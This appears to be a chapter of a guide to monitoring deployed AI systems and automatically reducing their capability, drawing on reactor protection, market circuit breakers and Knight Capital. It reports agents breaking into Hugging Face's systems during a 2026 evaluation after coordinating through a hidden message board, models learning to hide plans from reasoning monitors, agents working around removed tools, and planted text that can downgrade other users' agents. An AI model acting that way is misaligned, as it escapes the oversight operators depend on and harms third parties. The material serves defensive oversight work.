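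It also helps to rank the monitoring rules by the number of alarms they raise. Emerson, another supplier of control systems, suggests that the ten most frequent alarms in a plant should make up no more than about 5% of the total, and that engineers should step in if they exceed 20%. An AI operator can add to the ranking the share of each rule's alarms that led to any action. A rule that raises 900 alarms in a month and leads to no action needs a new threshold, or its data should be shown on a chart instead.

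Each remaining alarm needs a severity, an owner and a deadline. For the airline's assistant, they might look like this:

| Severity | Example | Owner | Deadline | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | The assistant cancels bookings that nobody asked to cancel | On-call engineer | 5 minutes | Page a deputy, then the head of the service |
| Medium | Errors on refund questions double | Team that runs the assistant | 2 hours | Page the on-call engineer |
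| Low | Answers get longer after a release | Person responsible for the release | Next working day | Raise it at the weekly review |

The deadline should depend on how fast harm builds up. If a fault does harm at rate *r*, the total is roughly

harm = *r* × (time to detect + time to reach someone + time to decide + time to act)

Suppose the assistant wrongly cancels 20 bookings a minute. If it takes two minutes to detect the fault, five to reach an engineer, ten to decide what to do and three to act, 400 travellers lose their bookings. Halving the time to reach the engineer would save only 50 of them. Half the losses occur during the decision, which written criteria for stopping the system would shorten. When even a quick human response would allow too much harm, the operator needs an automatic trigger.

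HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* uses the term "highly managed alarms" for alarms that someone must answer to maintain safety, and says they require more administration and documentation than others. An AI operator could reserve similar treatment for the few alarms its safety case depends on, with tested paging, trained staff and a record of every response.

Owners also need the authority to act. According to the website ComplianceHub.wiki, a 2026 advisory from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) describes an organisation whose analysts had little authority. Its security teams could not see one another's tools, did not talk to the people who ran the affected systems and had no procedure for escalating an alarm. A better detector would make little difference in such an organisation.

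With AI systems, the right owner may work for another company. The airline can turn off its assistant's booking tool, but only the model's provider can roll back the model. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the matters still to be clarified. Until they are, a deployer should agree on contacts and response times with its provider in advance.

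### Signals from agents

An agent leaves a trail of actions that software can count without judging any text:

| Signal | What to count | Harmless explanation | Possible fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burst of tool calls | Calls per minute and per task | An unusually large job | A loop, or attempts to get round an obstacle |
| Spending | Cost of each task so far | Long documents | A runaway agent or a stolen account |
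| Refused permissions | Denied requests, by tool | A permission lost in an update | An agent working outside its task |
| Unusual destinations | Addresses, accounts or files new to this kind of task | A new supplier | Data leaving the company |

Operators should measure these for each task as well as in total. An agent service that runs 100,000 tasks a day at an average of 40 cents spends $40,000 a day. One runaway task that costs $50 adds about 0.1% to that total, which nobody would notice, but it costs 125 times as much as an average task. Wang and colleagues found that identical requests can lead an agent to make very different numbers of calls, so the thresholds need generous margins.

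Refused access requests are a particularly useful signal when the operator has given an agent only the access its task requires. An agent that books flights has little reason to request payroll files, so a few refusals in a row are worth investigating. The signal is much less useful if permissions are so broad that the system never refuses anything.

Requiring two signals before raising an alarm reduces false alarms. Suppose one harmless task in 200 has a refused permission and one in 100 contacts a new destination. Separate rules would raise about 1,500 false alarms on 100,000 tasks. If the two events were independent, a rule that required both would raise about five. In practice they often have a common cause, such as a new supplier that the agent does not yet have permission to contact, so the real number would be higher. The combined rule also misses any fault that produces only one of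 the signals. It is therefore suited to paging the on-call engineer, while the separate signals can go to a queue for review during working hours.

Some faults involve several agents, and the counts for any one agent may look normal. An agent that leaves a note in a shared folder has made one ordinary file operation. To see that other agents are reading the note and replying, the operator has to compare activity across runs, for example by listing files that many unrelated tasks have opened.

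### Monitors that read reasoning or internal activity

Counts of an agent's actions rarely explain why it took them. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a second model can read it for signs of trouble, such as a plan to get round a restriction. This can distinguish an agent that mistyped a file name from one that searched for a password, and it may catch a plan before the agent carries it out. However, the written reasoning may leave out the real reason for a decision. If developers train a model to avoid being flagged by the monitor, it may learn to stop writing down the plan while still following it. Many customers cannot see a model's full reasoning, so they depend on the provider to read it.

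Other monitors examine the numbers a model computes internally while it works. One kind is a small classifier that learns to recognise patterns of activity that accompany deception, for example. Another translates the activity into text that people can read. In principle, such monitors could reveal something the model never wrote down, but only someone who runs the model can use them. In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey writes that tools for translating internal activity into text are becoming the basis of monitors that the company runs in production, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

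An alarm from one of these monitors is therefore a good reason to examine the agent's actions, but a burst of refused permissions is worth investigating even if the monitor raises no alarm.

### The alarms before the Hugging Face intrusion

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This happened during internal evaluations of the models' hacking ability, which ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products. No deployed product was involved. The case is still useful to people who run deployed systems, because a monitor raised an alarm two weeks before the intrusion and staff investigated the alarm.

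OpenAI's August technical report dates the earliest signals to May. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, where agents left notes for one another in a store of software packages. The team also saw agents accessing the internet without permission.

On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm about a port sweep, in which a program tries many network ports to see which respond. Responders connected it to an evaluation whose agents were using the message board and moving through the network. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI's report does not give their reasoning. A port sweep is easy to explain away during a test of hacking ability, because such a test is meant to produce suspicious behaviour. Operators of security or coding agents face the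 same difficulty, so they need to decide beforehand which actions would be unacceptable even during legitimate work.

The agents' heavy use of the package store made it unavailable late on 4 July, and another alarm followed on 5 July. This time responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of the store. They took it offline that day and revoked the agents' credentials, and the hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detection and response did not then know about the message board or understand the significance of the messages, although responders had identified the board on 27 June. If software had attached the June findings to the new alarm because both involved the same store, the people deciding whether to restart the evaluations would have had that information.

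OpenAI next detected suspicious activity on 19 July, about a week after the intrusion, and connected it to Hugging Face the following day. In its report, OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response. It also says that the guardrails used in its products would have identified the activity as unsafe. That may be true, but on 27 June the monitoring worked and the people who responded let the agents continue.

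OpenAI later set a target of paging someone within 30 minutes. An agent making one tool call a second could make 1,800 calls in that time. The target would help if an alarm sat unread in a queue, but it would not have changed the June decision. OpenAI's plans to centralise its incident response and monitor more of its models' written reasoning are more relevant to that failure, provided the responders also have clear criteria for stopping a run.

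### Preparing people and testing monitors

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) published guidance on incidents of this kind. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* contains ten voluntary practices in five stages. It uses the US government's new term for AI, "super intelligence" or SI.

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Build technical controls; prepare the organisation and its staff |
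| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; validate and secure the monitors |
| Respond | Collect, keep and analyse evidence; limit or shut down the activity |
| Recover | Check and strengthen containment before agents resume work |
| Report | Coordinate with those affected; notify the government; inform the public |

The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but the agencies say the practices may also apply to deployers. NSA (2026) adds that such incidents can happen at any stage, including deployment.

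The guidance defines a control incident as significant uninstructed actions by agents that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures. An incident need not harm anyone outside the organisation. A near-miss is an event that fell short of an incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Including near-misses gives staff a reason to report something like the May message board before it leads to damage.

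"Uninstructed" has a narrower meaning than a deployer might expect. If the airline's assistant issues refunds that nobody requested, that could be a control incident. If it does so because an outsider planted an instruction in a document, then under the guidance, the action counts as instructed and is not treated as the primary cause of a control incident. The airline still has a security incident, and travellers still lose money. Its alarms should therefore cover both cases, and responders can categorise the incident later.

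The guidance recommends setting indicators, criteria and severity scores in advance, though it leaves a common severity scale to future work. It also recommends channels through which outsiders can report incidents, and drills for detection, response, recovery and reporting. A useful drill measures each part of the response separately. If the on-call engineer answers in four minutes but needs 50 more to find someone authorized to stop the agent, faster paging will not solve the problem. Johnson reports that the guidance also calls for executives to be more closely involved in decisions to pause or restart work, after they have learned of the risks. For a deployed service, waiting for an executive at night could do more harm than a mistaken pause. The on-call engineer should be able to stop the system without approval, and an executive can then approve the restart.

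Operators need to test their monitors because a broken monitor raises no alarms, and neither does a working one when nothing is wrong. An operator can plant harmless imitations of known faults, such as an agent run that requests a forbidden file, and count how many raise an alarm. If a monitor catches all 20 planted cases, the operator can be 95% confident only that it catches more than about 86% of such cases, since 0.86²⁰ is about 5%. To show with the same confidence that it catches at least 99%, it would have to catch about 300 out of 300. The result applies only to faults that resemble the planted ones.

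The agencies also warn against relying solely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems, according to Johnson. People cannot read 10 million requests a day, but they can read a random sample of 200 that the monitors passed as harmless and investigate any fault they find. They should also send some of the planted cases to the on-call engineer without warning, to test whether the alarm reaches someone who recognises the fault and stops the agent in time.

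## When capability should be reduced automatically

A trigger limits a system before anyone has confirmed that something is wrong, so it will sometimes interrupt a healthy service. Whether to accept that depends on the probability *p* that the fault is real, the loss *L* that acting would avoid, and the cost *C* of reducing service. The operator should act when

*p* × *L* > *C*

or, put another way, when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. Suppose the airline loses $20,000 in sales and staff time if it turns off its assistant's booking tool. Against a fault that would cost $1,000,000, it should turn the tool off at any probability above 2%. Against a fault that would cost $100,000, the threshold is 20%.

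*L* covers only the loss that action can still prevent. If $300,000 of the $1,000,000 has already been lost when the alarm sounds, *L* is $700,000. *C* should include harm to people who depend on the service, which could be serious if, for example, nurses use an assistant to check drug doses.

The rule can justify acting on a weak suspicion. If pausing OpenAI's hacking test after the port sweep of June 2026 would have cost $20,000, and a break-in at another company would have cost $5 million (both figures are illustrative), a 0.4% chance of a break-in would have been enough to justify the pause.

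### When a person is too slow

A person can investigate an alarm before acting, and so avoid many unnecessary reductions in capability, but a real fault keeps doing harm in the meantime. Capability therefore has to be reduced automatically if harm could reach an unacceptable level before a person can respond. In the earlier example, a fault cancelled 20 bookings a minute and the engineer took 18 minutes after the alarm to stop it, so another 360 travellers lost their bookings. An airline that could tolerate only 100 would need an automatic trigger for that fault, but not for one that cancelled one booking an hour.

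Where no such level exists, the operator can weigh the costs. A trigger only has to hold the system in a reduced mode until a person arrives and decides. Let *r* be the harm per minute from a real fault, *c* the cost per minute of reduced service, *K* the cost of a restart and *T* the minutes a person needs. The trigger is worth having when

*p* × *r* × *T* > *c* × *T* + *K*

If each wrong cancellation costs $150, the fault costs $3,000 a minute. With *p* at 10%, *c* at $100 and *K* at $2,000, an 18-minute response makes the left side $5,400 and the right side $3,800, so the trigger is worth using. With a five-minute response, the figures are $1,500 and $2,500, and the airline does better by waiting for its engineer. The two sides are equal when the response takes ten minutes.

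Even well-prepared people take time to act. US stock exchanges halted trading automatically four times in March 2020, but staff at the futures exchange CME had to stop trading in related contracts by hand. They learned of each halt on a conference call that had opened before the halt began, and still stopped trading about a minute late. About 4,400 contracts were traded during these delays, according to the exchanges' *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021).

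### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million while its staff tried to work out what was wrong. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sets out the sequence of events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight's software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In 2003 the firm stopped using a feature called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that Power Peg used to determine when an order was complete, and did not retest the feature. In July 2012 it installed new code that reused Power Peg's switch, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. When the market opened on 1 August, that server ran the old code and kept sending orders for shares that customers had already received. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into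 4 million trades in 397 million shares, and Knight lost about $10 million a minute.

Knight had set a maximum position of $2 million for the account where the surplus trades collected, but no software enforced it. The unwanted positions totalled $6.65 billion, so at the average pace they would have passed $2 million in less than a second. An automatic limit a hundred times higher would still have stopped the server after about 80 seconds, with 3% of the final position. Senior staff saw the account growing, but their display raised no alerts, did not show the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. The account also mixed trades from several sources, so nobody could quickly tell where the surplus trades came from.

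While trying to fix the problem, staff made it worse. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which caused the reused switch to start Power Peg on those as well. An automatic rollback could have made the same mistake sooner. A trigger should therefore start a response that is safe whatever the cause, such as disconnecting the system from the market, and leave the repair to people. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first the SEC brought under its rule on brokers' access to markets (SEC, 2013).

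The SEC also points out that Knight had no check comparing the orders leaving the software with those entering it. Such a check needs no baseline and should raise few false alarms. The airline could likewise stop its booking tool as soon as the tool has made more cancellations than travellers have confirmed.

### How much to trust an alarm

Many faults in AI systems do not break a clear rule, so triggers often have to rely on detectors that are sometimes wrong. Suppose a fault occurs in one of every 1,000 periods, and a detector catches 99% of faults but also raises an alarm in 1% of healthy periods. In a million periods, it will catch 990 of the 1,000 faults and raise 9,990 false alarms, so only about 9% of its alarms (990 of 10,980) will be real faults.

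If the fault would cost $1,000,000, a 9% chance of it means an expected loss of about $90,000, so the airline should spend $20,000 to turn off the tool. If the fault would cost $100,000, the expected loss is only about $9,000, and the airline should look for more evidence first.

A second and third detector can supply that evidence. If all three are equally good and err independently, at least two of them raise an alarm in 99.97% of faults but in only 0.03% of healthy periods. When at least two raise an alarm, the chance of a fault is about 77%, which justifies turning off the tool in either case. The table compares the policies over a million periods, assuming that acting prevents the whole loss.

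| Policy | Trips | Missed faults | Total cost if a fault costs $1,000,000 | Total cost if a fault costs $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 0 | 1,000 | $1,000 million | $100 million |
| Act on one detector | 10,980 | 10 | $230 million | $221 million |
| Act on two of three | about 1,300 | fewer than 1 | $26 million | $26 million |

For the cheaper fault, acting on a single detector costs more than twice as much as never acting. If three independent detectors are running and only one raises an alarm, the probability of a real fault falls to about one in 100,000, because the other two would almost certainly have caught it. The airline should therefore ignore a lone alarm even when a fault would cost $1,000,000.

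### Voting in nuclear reactors

Reactors use the same kind of vote to decide on a trip, in which control rods drop into the core and shut it down. Here is how several voting rules would perform with the detectors above:

| Alarms needed | False trips | Missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 of 2 | 2% | 0.01% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 2 of 4 | 0.06% | 0.0004% |

Many US reactors shut down automatically when at least two of four sensor channels trip. *Reactor Protection System* (2008), a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) training manual, explains this choice by comparing how voting rules handle sensor failures and testing. Under a one-of-two rule, a single false alarm shuts down a healthy reactor. A two-of-three rule still works if one sensor gives a false alarm or misses a real problem. But technicians test a channel by putting it in the tripped state, and then either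 of the others can shut down the plant alone. With four channels, they can bypass the channel being tested and still have a two-of-three vote.

The votes must be about the same measurement. If one channel shows high pressure in the containment building and another shows low steam pressure, the reactor keeps running. It shuts down if a second channel also shows low steam pressure. The airline could hold a similar vote on wrong cancellations using three checks: comparing cancellations with travellers' confirmations, having a model read the conversations, and counting travellers who rebook the same flight within ten minutes.

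The reactor's protection system also needs electricity to keep the reactor running, so losing all four of its power supplies causes a trip (an automatic shutdown), but losing one does not. An AI operator can copy this by counting a monitor that stops reporting as a vote for reducing capability automatically. Otherwise, a fault that stops the monitors from reporting also removes the protection.

### When detectors fail together

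The 77% figure depends on the detectors making their mistakes independently. Suppose one in ten of each detector's false alarms comes from something that sets off all three, such as a fare sale that changes what everyone asks about. The chance that an agreed alarm is real then drops from 77% to about 45%. If half of the false alarms have shared causes, it drops to 16%, below the 20% needed to act on a $100,000 fault. If all of them do, the vote adds nothing and the chance is back to 9%.

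Voting also helps less when the detectors miss the same faults. If half of each detector's misses are common to all three, the vote misses about 0.5% of faults, 17 times as many as if the misses were independent. Three monitors that read the same incomplete log may be little better than one.

At the Salem 1 reactor in New Jersey, a shared cause disabled both breakers needed for an automatic shutdown. On 25 February 1983 the protection system correctly sent a shutdown signal, but the breakers stuck and did not cut power to the control rods. An operator shut down the reactor by hand about 30 seconds later, according to the NRC's *Bulletin 83-01* (1983). The NRC's *Generic Implications of ATWS Events at the Salem Nuclear Plant* attributes the failure to improper maintenance, which had worn the same part in both breakers. Both breakers had also failed three days earlier. An operator had shut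 down the reactor by hand that time too, and according to an NRC analysis, investigators concentrated on why the operator had done so and did not discover that the breakers had failed.

Two breakers that each fail once in 1,000 attempts would fail together once in a million only if their failures were independent. When one has just failed, the other may well have the same defect. So NRC analysts used a conditional probability for the second set of equipment when they assessed another trip in 1983 with one set out of action.

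Making the parts different reduces the problem. The NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual* (2009) describes channels with separate sensors, cable routes and power supplies, and automatic shutdowns triggered by many different physical quantities. The Calvert Cliffs plant added a second shutdown system that has its own pressure instruments and cuts the power at a different point. The equivalent for an AI agent would be two ways of stopping it, such as halting its software and having the booking system reject its credentials. The operator should test both, because an agent that ignores a halt can still do harm if its credentials work.

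### Leaving a margin

A trigger set exactly at the limit acts too late. The NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021) requires automatic protection to correct a problem before the reactor exceeds a safety limit, with an allowance for measurement error. That allowance must cover 95% of the random errors with 95% confidence.

In the plant design that the NRC training manual covers, operators get a warning when coolant pressure reaches 2,350 pounds per square inch, and the reactor shuts down automatically at 2,400. Calvert Cliffs' second shutdown system acts at 2,450. The manual discusses serious damage to the cooling system only above 3,200.

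An AI operator can work backwards from a limit in the same way. Suppose the airline will accept at most $50,000 of suspicious refunds in a day, and its agents can issue up to $3,000 a minute. If the running total is two minutes old and stopping the tool takes another minute, $9,000 can go out after the total reaches the trip point. Recording errors might leave out a further $2,000. The trip point should be $50,000 − $9,000 − $2,000 = $39,000. An alarm at perhaps $30,000 would give a person a chance to act first.

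Instruments also drift. A sensor that can drift by 0.25% in six months needs a two-year allowance of 1% if all four six-month errors go in the same direction (4 × 0.25%), but 0.5% if they are independent (√4 × 0.25%). Operators of AI monitors should regularly measure drift on known cases, because a change in traffic can shift a monitor's scores overnight.

The comparison with reactors is strongest for quantities such as money spent, files deleted or messages sent, where an operator can decide how much is too much. Reactor limits come from detailed safety analysis, and deriving a limit for misleading answers is much harder.

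The rule for setting a nuclear reactor's overpower trip, the power level that triggers an automatic shutdown, would suit AI agents particularly well. When the reactor is running between roughly 20% and full power, the trip point is set about ten percentage points above the current level. It falls automatically as power falls, but rises only when an operator presses a button. An agent's spending limit could likewise fall automatically in quiet periods and rise only when a person agrees.

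### Waiting before a trip and before a restart

A persistence requirement delays the trigger until an alarm has lasted for several checks. If each check has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance that three in a row are all wrong is one in a million. But successive checks are rarely independent. A five-minute average recalculated every minute shares four fifths of its data with the previous one, so a single burst of odd traffic can keep it high for several checks. Waiting for three checks also adds two minutes if they run every minute. In that time the airline would have 40 more bookings cancelled, and Knight would have lost about $20 million more. Persistence works best when the measurement is noisy and the harm builds slowly.

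Operators need a separate rule for restoring normal service. One option is to use two limits, as with alarms. If the airline slows its assistant when the queue passes 500 requests, it might restore full speed only when the queue falls below 300.

That method fails when reducing capability changes the measurement. With the booking tool off, wrong cancellations drop to zero whether or not anyone has fixed the fault. If a trigger turned the tool back on after ten minutes without a wrong cancellation, an unfixed fault would resume and take two minutes to detect again. The airline would lose 40 bookings every 12 minutes, or 200 an hour.

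A latch prevents this by keeping the system in the reduced mode until a person resets it. After Salem, the NRC required operators to show how they would analyse each unscheduled shutdown and decide when a restart was safe. It also required equipment that records the data needed to find the cause. Latching makes false trips more disruptive, since service stays reduced until someone investigates the alarm. It is still worthwhile when the harm is hard to undo or when the reduction hides the fault. An overloaded service can usually recover automatically, because the queue length still shows whether the problem has passed.

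### Where US markets set their limits

Market-wide circuit breakers (MWCBs) halt all US share trading when the S&P 500 index falls far enough below the previous day's close. The exchanges adopted the following thresholds in 2012, and the MWCB Working Group recommended keeping them.

| Fall in the index | Halt |
|---|---|
| 7% | 15 minutes, at most once a day, and only before 3:25 p.m. |
| 13% | 15 minutes, at most once a day, and only before 3:25 p.m. |
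| 20% | Rest of the day |

The exchanges reached these figures after their thresholds proved too low in 1997 and too high in 2010. In 1988 they set the thresholds at falls of 250 and 400 points in the Dow Jones index, which then meant 12% and 19%. By October 1997 share prices had risen so much that the first threshold, although now 350 points, meant a fall of only 4.54%. A fall of that size halted trading on 27 October, and the market closed for the day when it reached the second threshold, at a fall of about 7%. SEC staff judged the thresholds much too low, since the index had fallen by at least 4.54% on 11 earlier days since 1945. The exchanges switched to percentages and raised the first threshold to 10%. On 6 May 2010 the index dropped about 9% and rebounded within minutes without a halt, so they lowered the threshold to 7%. An AI operator who reduces a system's capability whenever it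 refuses 300 requests an hour will have the same problem as the exchanges did in 1997, because refusals will increase as usage grows. The operator should set the threshold as a percentage of requests instead.

Each of the four trading halts in March 2020 began when the index had fallen 7%. On 16 March, it had fallen that far one second after the market opened, before most of its stocks had completed their opening auctions. The working group kept the rule that allows such early halts. It found that price quotes steadied after trading resumed, and concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. However, the group consisted of exchanges and advisers from trading firms, so some members were assessing a mechanism they run, and nobody can observe how those days would have gone without a halt.

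A publicly known limit can also change behaviour. Traders who expect a halt may trigger it by rushing to sell first, which economists call the magnet effect. In 2016 an advisory subcommittee cited signs of this in China and wanted to return the first threshold to around 10%.

The evidence from March 2020 suggests the opposite. The index fell 6.07% on 11 March without reaching the 7% threshold, and 12.18% on 16 March without reaching the 13% threshold. The World Federation of Exchanges (WFE), the exchanges' trade body, examined individual trades and quotes and found that traders tended to trade less aggressively just before the halts. The working group had no data on the 20% threshold, so it drew no conclusion about it. That threshold might well have a stronger effect, because it would stop trading for the rest of the day.

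A theoretical study gives less support for trading halts. MIT Sloan describes a model by the economist Hui Chen and co-authors in which a market with a circuit breaker generally has lower prices than the same market without one. Unlike the 2020 data, the model can isolate the breaker's effect, but its result depends on assumptions about how investors behave.

AI agents that can see their remaining budget might also hurry before it runs out. An operator can test for this by giving agents identical tasks with different budgets and comparing how fast they spend them.

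### The case against automatic triggers

False trips hurt users. If a period lasts five minutes, the single detector described earlier would trip a healthy service nearly three times a day, costing $20,000 each time. The two-of-three vote would do so about once every 12 days. Restricting fewer functions also reduces the cost of a false trip. If the airline can block only cancellations for $2,000, the probability of a $100,000 fault needed to justify the reduction falls from 20% to 2%, and one alarm is enough. But for some services any interruption is dangerous, and the operator may do better to pay for a faster human response.

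An attacker who learns what triggers a trip can provoke one to shut down the service. The airline can limit the damage by restricting a trip to the accounts or tools involved, and by counting completed refunds, which are harder to fake than suspicious messages. It could also allow only one automatic trip a day, as with the 7% and 13% market halts, but an attacker could use up that trip before starting the real attack. Other attackers will stay just below the threshold. A trip at 50 suspicious refunds an hour allows 49 an hour, or 1,176 a day, so the airline also needs a daily limit.

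Staff may also disable a trigger that keeps interrupting their work. Reactor operators sometimes need to bypass a trip, such as during testing, but the design makes it hard to bypass too much. In the plants that the NRC training manual describes, bypassing one channel of a trip takes a key, and operators have only one key for each kind of trip. Some bypasses end automatically when the reactor leaves the conditions that justified them. In Westinghouse plants, if a second bypass breaker is closed while the first is closed, both open. The NRC estimates imply that if the protection system did not work, the risk of core damage would be 1,300 times as high at the Surry plant and 450 times as high at Sequoyah.

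An AI operator can require a named person to approve each override of an automatic reduction, show the override on the on-call engineer's screen and make it expire after an hour. An agent may be able to change these controls, so the software that triggers the reduction has to run under an account the agent cannot use, on machines it cannot reach.

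## What the system may still do after a reduction

After a trigger or a person reduces a system's capability, the system runs in a defined state called a reduced mode. Engineers need to design these modes in advance, because they will hesitate to use an off switch if it is their only option.

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) is an early proposal for running a model in a reduced mode. It sorts the options into limits on who may use the model, how often, with which capabilities and for what purposes, with shutdown as the final option. Developers could combine these, setting a higher threshold for more severe measures. The proposal applies only to models that developers serve themselves, since nobody can enforce such limits on a model whose weights people have downloaded.

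A shutdown becomes more disruptive as more products depend on the model. O'Brien and colleagues point out that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its Galactica model after three days, before many products depended on either.

### From slower service to a full stop

The table lists the modes roughly from mildest to strongest, although a restriction on a few users can affect everyone else less than a rollback would.

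| Reduced mode | Faults it contains | What it leaves | Cost to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Loops, runaway spending, bulk misuse | Single harmful actions | Waiting |
| Human approval of risky actions | Rare mistakes that are hard to undo | Wrong answers, and errors the approver cannot see | Delay and extra work |
| No tools, or no write access | Harmful actions | Wrong answers | People finish the task themselves |
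| Weaker model | Misuse that needs the stronger model's skill, faults in one model | Bad documents, prompts and tools | Poorer answers |
| Rollback | Faults that came with a release | Faults in outside data, and the old version's bugs | Loss of new features |
| Restriction by user or use | Misuse by a known group, failures in one kind of task | Faults that affect everyone | Total loss for some, none for others |
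| Full stop | Anything new the system would do | Unfinished tasks, and harm from losing the service | Total loss |

A rate limit slows genuine requests along with faulty ones. Suppose the airline's assistant attempts 20 wrong cancellations a minute while travellers ask for five real ones. If the airline caps cancellations at five a minute, and wrong and real requests get through in proportion to their numbers, then four wrong cancellations and one real one succeed each minute. Over the engineer's 18-minute response, 72 travellers lose their bookings instead of 360, but four out of five genuine requests fail.

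Human approval has the same weakness as reading alarms, because people who see mostly harmless requests stop looking closely. The airline can therefore ask for approval only for actions that are hard to undo, and let travellers confirm their own cancellations. Software should build the confirmation screen from the actual call to the booking system, because a model about to cancel the wrong flight may also describe the cancellation wrongly.

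Removing write access is often a good compromise. The assistant can still look up a booking and explain the rules, but it cannot change anything. It can also still quote last year's fee from a faulty document, so removing write access works better when the fault is in the booking tool than when it is in a document.

A rollback can be slow, and GPT-4o's took about a day. The old version may also be unable to read data the new one wrote, and it brings back any security holes the new one closed.

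Narrow restrictions require information that the operator may not have. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and a less restricted version, Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

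For customers who cannot safely lose the service, O'Brien and colleagues suggest agreeing on a substitute beforehand. This could be continued access for a list of approved users, an earlier model, conventional software or human staff. They also want contracts to permit these reductions, so that a developer does not have to weigh a breach of contract during an emergency.

### Claude Fable 5's switch to a weaker model

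Anthropic applies a reduced mode to individual requests. Filters called classifiers screen the traffic to Fable 5. According to Anthropic, at the model's launch in June 2026 the classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation, which means training a competing model on Claude's answers. When a classifier flagged a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user got a notice.

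Anthropic said fallbacks happened in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes justified fallbacks as well as mistaken ones, so it is not an error rate. The average also shows little about which users are most affected. If biologists accounted for 4% of sessions and 90% of theirs fell back, while 1% of everyone else's did, the overall rate would be 4.6%.

Anthropic set the classifiers to flag many requests it knew were probably harmless. This safety margin makes harmful requests less likely to get through, and someone who finds a small gap in the filter may reach only the harmless requests in the margin. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the model launched with almost all biology questions blocked because waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

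Anthropic has since made its cybersecurity filtering stricter and its biology filtering narrower. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, which led to the export controls. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. In August, a narrower biology filter cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* cautions that a provider can retune a classifier without changing the model, so any measured rate applies only to the time it was measured.

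Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* sets out the rules for Fable 5 and its successors, 5.1 and 5.2:

| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| Offensive hacking techniques | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Biology with both helpful and dangerous uses, such as virology | Opus 5 answers |
| Some work on building advanced language models | Opus 5 answers |
| Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | Blocked, with no substitute |

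Claude's apps notify the user of a switch to a weaker model, and a label shows which model answered. The conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never saw can cause a switch. Someone might therefore be able to downgrade other people's agents by planting suspicious text on a web page.

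Companies that use Fable through Anthropic's API must set up the fallback themselves. Until they do, a blocked request returns status code 200 with a reason for stopping, so an operator who counts only status codes would record it as a success.

*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* defends the arrangement by arguing that a user's practical alternative to getting Opus 5% of the time is getting it all the time. This is a good argument for a person choosing between models, but it is less convincing for a company with an automated process, where an occasional change of model in the middle of a task may cause more trouble than a model that is always slightly weaker.

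### Reductions that users cannot see

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with one reduction that it did not announce to affected users. According to mkotlikov's *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, the model's system card (the developer's technical report) describes a safeguard for requests about building advanced language models. Fable 5 still answered these requests itself, but less effectively. The methods included altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity and adding a small amount of training. The user would see no refusal, notice or change of model.

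After protests, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguard visible. Willison quotes the company as also promising that flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8, with a notice every time, and that the API would return a reason.

Hiding a reduction can make the filter harder to evade, because an attacker who sees a notice knows the filter has flagged the request and can keep rewording it until the notice stops appearing. But the filter also flags innocent people, who then get worse work without any warning to check it. A hidden reduction also interferes with their monitoring, since a company that tracks the success rate of its own test tasks would see a drop in quality and might spend days looking for a bug in its own software.

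Hidden or poorly marked reductions also undermine outside testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that professional testers could not readily tell whether Fable 5 or a lesser model had answered, and that several organisations could not evaluate the model fully. To limit what an attacker learns, a provider can withhold the exact rule that a request broke while still disclosing that it has reduced the service.

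### Agents that work around a limit

A reduced mode is an obstacle for an agent, and developers train agents to get past obstacles. If the airline removes its assistant's booking tool, the assistant might find that it can still email the back office and ask for a cancellation.

Microsoft addresses this in a draft code of conduct for its models, published in September 2026. The 37-page document is meant to keep humans in meaningful control (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), a model must accept shutdown and fail a task rather than work around the rules.

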